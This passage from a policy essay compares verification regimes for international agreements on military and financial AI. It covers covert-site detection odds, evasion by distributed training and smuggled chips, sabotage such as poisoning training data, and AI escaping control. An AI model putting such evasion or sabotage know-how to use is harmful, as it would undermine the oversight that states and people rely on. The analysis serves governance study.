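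More recently, Strider, an intelligence firm, counted 856 organisations behind China's AI development, many with ties to the military or defence contractors. Strider sells this kind of information, and its count includes organisations involved in any kind of AI, so it does not show that AGI projects have multiplied since 2017.

### Why most alarms would be false

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combined verification methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. For example, if satellite images, chip records and whistleblowers had independent yearly chances of 30%, 40% and 50% of exposing a covert site, the probability that all three missed it would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Together they would expose 79% of covert sites within a year. If the chance of exposure were constant throughout the year, they would expose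 only about 32% within three months, which may be long enough to complete a training run.

Suppose also that one site in 200 is covert and that 5% of innocent sites raise an alarm each year. Among 1,000 sites, the monitor would receive about 4 true alarms and 50 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is right is:

(0.005 × 0.79) / (0.005 × 0.79 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 7%

The monitor could wait until two of the three sources agreed. This changes the results as shown below, if each source wrongly flags about 1.7% of innocent sites, which gives the same 5% for all three together.

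| When the monitor raises an alarm | Covert sites caught in a year | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Any one source is suspicious | 79% | 7% |
| At least two sources are suspicious | 35% | 67% |

The 67% figure is optimistic, because an innocent site can mislead several sources at once. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, looks suspicious in both overhead images and electricity records. Even so, the table suggests responding to one suspicious source with cheap, private steps, such as new satellite images or a request for an explanation, and demanding an inspection only after a second source also raises suspicion.

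If inspectors followed up every alarm raised by a single source, they would inspect about 50 innocent operators and 4 guilty ones. An agreement might allow seven visits a year, the number the United States wanted for the test ban. Inspectors who chose those seven at random from the 54 alarms would have a 44% chance of visiting at least one covert site. States may also hesitate to demand inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand them on suspicion since 1997, and none is known to have done so.

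In a crisis, analysts may accept weaker evidence because they fear missing something. If this doubled the false-alarm rate to 10%, fewer than 5% of alarms would point to a real covert site, even if the monitor detected every one. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments claimed with great confidence that Iraq possessed banned weapons, but searches afterwards found no stockpiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that relies on detecting rivals' AI projects and threatening to sabotage them. Under such a system, a false alarm could lead to an attack on an innocent site.

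A false accusation usually does less harm in finance, because a supervisor can investigate privately and correct its mistake. But if the investigation leaked, investors might withdraw their money before the firm could clear itself.

### Whether small or distributed programmes can be found

One reason for pessimism is that a covert programme doesn't need one large site. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Clark (2025) describes improvements to DiLoCo, a training method in which distant groups of chips exchange data less often. The new version shares parts of the model in turn and lets the chips keep working during the exchange. Prime Intellect had already used an open version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters. That is small by current standards, but each site in a larger run might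 look like any of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity will fail before other parts of enforcement as violations come to need less compute.

The usual reply is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for chips already sold, which wear out and fall behind newer ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if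 they made a serious effort.

In their summary of a proposed deal between the United States and China, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. They conclude that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. But the remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough to train a very capable model. The covert project would also catch up if an agreement stopped the open projects from advancing.

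The reply is fairly convincing for a programme that aims to lead the world, because such a programme would need many chips for years. It is much weaker for a programme that could be dangerous without leading, such as a cyber unit that fine-tunes a downloaded model or a fund that gives an undeclared agent control of its trades. To find those, a monitor would have to rely mainly on insiders and on evidence of what the systems do, such as break-ins on others' networks or unusual orders on an exchange.

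## Proposals between states compared

A government can order a bank to open its records, but to monitor a rival's army it has to spy or offer something in return for information. Proposals for monitoring AI between states range from exchanges of notes to foreign inspectors inside military data centres, and states have so far accepted only the mildest.

### Notices, visits and hotlines

A confidence-building measure is a step states take to lower the risk of misreading each other without limiting their weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the modern form to the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to exchange information about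 major military activities. The Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military data.

One proposal is to extend the Vienna Document, which the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) last revised in 2011, to cover AI. The document requires a state to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and to accept up to three inspections a year. These thresholds suit AI badly because a unit of 200 people could launch thousands of autonomous drones without having to give notice. An extended document could set a threshold for the number of such weapons in an exercise, or add them to the yearly exchange of military information. Inspectors could watch the drones fly but could not see whether they were set to wait for an officer's approval.

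A state that ignores the Vienna Document faces no penalty. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops near their border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, and invaded less than two weeks later. Its silence could be read as a warning, though satellite images had already shown the troops. Satellite images cannot show software, so a state's refusal to answer questions about its software might be the only warning.

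States could also take less demanding measures. In 2013 the OSCE states agreed to share lists of the terms they use in cyber security, with a common glossary as a later goal. A glossary for military AI would help clarify what each state counts as AI. The Dutch, for example, do not count the algorithm in their automatic naval gun.

Puscas finds that states with opposed views on autonomous weapons all support confidence-building measures, but for different reasons. The Non-Aligned Movement insists that these measures must not replace a treaty. Turkey wants to give them priority, and Britain has argued that they would be needed even with a treaty. This support may therefore weaken once someone proposes a particular measure.

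The main objection to these measures is that disclosure helps an enemy. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that nobody would read the final report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. Advocates can reply that confidence-building has never required such details. States report how many tanks they have under the Vienna Document, but not where the armour is thin. This reply works for notices and hotlines, but it works less well for AI than for tanks because a rival would want to know other details about AI systems more than their number.

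### The summit in A Coruña

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on the military use of AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed. About 60 countries, including the United States, had supported a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

The A Coruña declaration sets out voluntary principles, with no verification. Its signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and support testing, clear chains of command and, where security allows, sharing information about national oversight. A state that broke these commitments would risk only embarrassment, yet the two leading AI powers refused to sign, which makes a stricter agreement look less likely.

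### The American–Chinese channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In a statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

Such a channel could be useful within minutes. If an American military agent built to spy on one Chinese network spread to the computers of a clearing house, China might take this for the start of an attack. An American official could use the channel to say that it was an accident and explain how to stop the agent. A similar call could help after an accident with a company's model, so the channel might cover both sectors.

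The official would also have to admit that the United States had been inside a Chinese network, which is a strong reason to stay silent. China would have no way to check the explanation and might not take the call. Its defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Supporters can answer that the 1963 hotline had no verification either, and that in a crisis both governments would want to avoid a war that neither had chosen. This seems right for accidents, but the channel is almost useless for deliberate violations, because a government that hides a programme will not report it.

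### The draft instrument on autonomous weapons

The main venue for binding rules has been Geneva, where a group of government experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's provisional draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also limit each weapon's targets, area and duration, and make sure they can switch it off in time.

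The draft would give an outside monitor almost no information, because it provides for no inspections and no outside body to receive reports. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. States could exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for stronger rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but its additions do not concern verification either.

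The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had deleted a paragraph the day before because some delegations thought its "shall" sounded like a treaty. Austria said it regretted the deletion because the paragraph had covered manufacturing. Under the December draft, states were not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. The deletion matters for monitoring because inspectors can visit a factory or count a stockpile much more easily than they can observe a weapon's use in battle.

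Another late change may help a future monitor. The chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This would avoid the gap in the American directive, which exempts some weapons that are semi-autonomous only because of their instructions.

The definition still leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven. It also covers some weapons that do not use AI, since not all autonomous weapons rely on it (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The convention does not cover financial systems at all.

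### What the Geneva conference decided

The convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries, with Brazil and Austria among their leaders, formally proposed negotiations.

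The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had told a preparatory meeting that existing law was sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. A monitor would then have no common standard to check states against.

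On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, the conference gave the expert group two more years. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the group's mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

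The Geneva decision is a mandate for further drafting and contains no verification. The expert group's chair summarised the elements on which the experts will build as human control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability, and he listed no outside checks. Nakamitsu was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. States that cannot agree to discuss compliance with the convention's rules on mines are unlikely to admit inspectors to drone factories by 2028.

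Critics of an agreement without verification say it would restrain only honest states. Its advocates can point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which a group of states negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after talks there disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty relies mainly on yearly reports by its members, who have destroyed tens of millions of mines. For many years it also made some non-members reluctant to use mines.

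That record is only partly encouraging. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. An army also needs time to replace destroyed mines, whereas it could restore a drone's autonomy with a software update. A ban without verification might shape what armies buy in peacetime, but it gives a rival little assurance in a war.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

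Hendrycks and colleagues think states already restrain each other without a treaty. They expect that if one state tried to build AI that could give it dominance, or that might escape its control, its rivals would disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

The rivals would start with spying, perhaps through a flaw in the phones or messaging software of an AI company's staff. They could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly attack the computers that control a site's power or cooling. Physical strikes on data centres would follow, then threats to targets unrelated to AI. A state could bury its data centre to protect the project, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could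 sabotage the site in the meantime.

Under this plan, states would disclose information to avoid attack. A government whose data centre only runs a chatbot for the public has a reason to let its rivals confirm this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections for this purpose. They also speculate that an AI inspector could read the code on site and report only whether the site was creating a dangerous new model. The operator could erase the AI inspector afterwards, so it would not retain secrets as a human inspector might.

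The threat would cover a defence ministry, and in principle a trading firm, that trained a frontier model. It would not cover most other military and financial uses of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to military strength, and a rival has no reason to bomb a bank because its AI agents can move money.

The plan might start the war it is meant to prevent. It requires a state to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's computers will soon produce, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that nobody could mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues stress fully automated AI research as the danger sign, but AI takes over research gradually, so there is no obvious day on which an attack becomes justified. A state that waits too long loses its chance to attack, which gives it a reason to act on weak evidence.

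Secret sabotage also makes the threat less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. A nervous government could also mistake ordinary failures for sabotage and retaliate, and such failures can be frequent. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly about eight times a day without any sabotage.

To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance how they would respond at each stage of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and prepare cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles. They also propose an understanding that states will not fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Their main argument is that rivals would threaten powerful AI projects whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is better to manage the threat than to ignore it.

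Their last point is persuasive, and the precautions would limit the damage from an attack, but they would not settle which projects warrant one. Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, which is doubtful for sites below about 10 megawatts. Past sabotage has a mixed record. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. States might likewise respond to threats against visible data centres by building hidden ones.

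### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests.

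Under the IAEA's system, a state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and return to check that none is missing. If they find a serious violation, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could treat chips the same way. States would declare their large clusters and training runs, and inspectors would check these with the counts, seals and repeated calculations that researchers have proposed for declared sites.

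An exact copy of the nuclear inspection system would exempt the leading military powers, which are the states whose AI programmes most need watching. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China. Those five choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection, and the IAEA has never inspected their weapons programmes.

Countries can also cite military secrecy to keep out international inspectors. In 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military, and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

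Some proposals for an international AI agency avoid the problem of monitoring military programmes by excluding them. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries for adopting and enforcing agreed standards, instead of inspecting each company. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. The scheme would cover trading firms through their national regulators, but not defence ministries.

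Advocates of wider inspections reply that rivals have opened military sites before. Under New START, the nuclear treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Together they carried out more than 300 inspections. Crews covered sensitive equipment, and inspectors counted the warheads without learning how they worked.

New START shows that inspectors can be allowed into classified sites, but both countries wanted to know the same simple number, and each got as much access as it gave. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The closest equivalent in AI is a count of chips, which an agency might persuade the great powers to accept because it reveals little about any particular weapon. Access to the logs of a targeting system would be far harder to obtain.

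### A treaty that halts development

The most intrusive plan would stop AI development at a fixed level. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if developers build it soon, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those above 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as much computation as the ban would allow.

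Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it to a monitored site. The limit is this low so that a cluster below it could not break the ban in any useful time. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could have reached it in nine days.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Without this rule, better methods would gradually make the limit on compute meaningless. The ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, since researchers can develop ideas with almost no equipment. If a state broke the agreement, the others could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to disabling the project by force, so the treaty ultimately relies on much the same threat as Hendrycks and colleagues' plan.

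These limits would apply to any owner, including a ministry or a fund. They would restrict the creation of more powerful models but not the use of existing ones. An army could still connect a 2025 model to its targeting system, and a bank could still let one make payments.

A halt rewards cheating, because a state that secretly continues may gain a decisive lead over those that stop. Hendrycks and colleagues add that armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. They expect a treaty without verification to fail, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work.

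MIRI's reply is that verification is central to its draft, and that winning the race is worthless if nobody can control the result. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this second claim. Let G be what a cheating state would gain from a controlled superintelligence, L what it would lose if the system escaped control, and P the penalty if others stop the project first. If q is the chance of losing control and d the chance of being stopped, the expected value of cheating is:

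(1 − d) × [(1 − q)G − qL] − dP

Suppose that G is 100, L is 1,000 and P is 50, in arbitrary units.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Chance of being stopped (d) | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | +45 |
| 1% | 79% | −21 |
| 10% | 32% | −23 |
| 10% | 79% | −42 |

The two values of d are illustrative chances of exposing a hidden site within three months and within a year. A state that sees little danger will cheat if it can finish in three months. A state that sees a 10% danger will not cheat even if nobody is watching, because the expected loss exceeds the gain. With these values, the turning point is about 9%.

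So a halt can survive imperfect verification if leaders on both sides share MIRI's fears, but otherwise it needs very good verification. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fear would be enough. They suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Such officials would be putting a higher value on G, or counting a rival's victory as a loss nearly as bad as L. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

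### What finance does without a treaty

The Financial Stability Board's members agree on standards, and each applies them through its own law. The Board has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. The Basel Committee, which sets capital rules for banks, works the same way. Its decisions have no legal force, but its members examine each other's rules and publish grades. In 2014 they graded the European Union, home to several members, "materially non-compliant".

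Non-binding rules have more effect when a bad assessment costs a country money. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, sends assessors from other countries to examine a member's system. It publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere then look more closely at customers from those countries. No treaty obliges a listed country to reform, but many do so to get off the list.

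Trager and colleagues borrowed from this model when they proposed certifying countries. Part of it could also apply to defence. Allied lawyers could review how a ministry tests and approves its autonomous weapons without learning how any one weapon works, much as assessors examine a country's bank supervision. NATO members could start by reviewing one another. The penalty could be loss of access to the most advanced chips, which almost every country has to import, rather than to banks, though smuggling would weaken it.

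The motive for cooperation carries over less easily from banking to defence. Supervisors share confidential information because a bank that fails abroad may damage their own banks. An army usually benefits when a rival's weapon fails, so it has no reason to help repair the fault. But a false nuclear alarm or a cyber agent that nobody can stop endangers both sides, and in these cases defence ministries have most reason to cooperate as bank supervisors do.

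Financial coordination is also slow. The Basel Committee took until December 2017 to finish its main reforms after the 2008 crisis, and Britain has postponed most of them until January 2027. National supervisors can manage with slow international standards because they already have power over their own firms, but states trying to monitor each other's armies have no comparable power.

### The proposals side by side

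The financial arrangements stand in the last row for contrast.

| Proposal | What states disclose | Who gets access | How compliance is checked | After a breach | Military AI | Financial AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Vienna Document | Exercises and forces, perhaps with AI weapons | Foreign officers, on a few short visits | Visitors watch and compare | Questions and protests | Weapons in large exercises | No |
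| A Coruña declaration | Oversight arrangements, voluntarily | Nobody | No checks | Embarrassment | Yes, in general terms | No |
| American–Chinese channel | Incidents, if a government chooses | Nobody | No checks | Talks may stop | Accidents | Perhaps accidents |
| Autonomous weapons instrument, as drafted | Review practices, voluntarily | Nobody | Each state checks itself | The state investigates itself | Autonomous weapons only | No |
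| Threatened sabotage | Enough to avoid an attack | Spies, and inspectors by consent | Spying and inspection | Sabotage, then possibly strikes | Frontier development | Only a fund that trains a frontier model |
| Inspection agency | Large clusters and training runs | International inspectors | Chip counts, seals, repeated calculations | Referral to other states; loss of trade | Only if the great powers give up the usual exemption | Large clusters |
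| Halt above a set level | Every cluster above 16 H100s | Inspectors at all such clusters | Chip tracking and checks on use | Sanctions, and force in the last resort | New models, but not the use of old ones | New models, but not the use of old ones |
| Financial standards | Survey answers and national rules | Reviewers from other countries | Peer review with published results | Pressure abroad, legal penalties at home | No | Yes |
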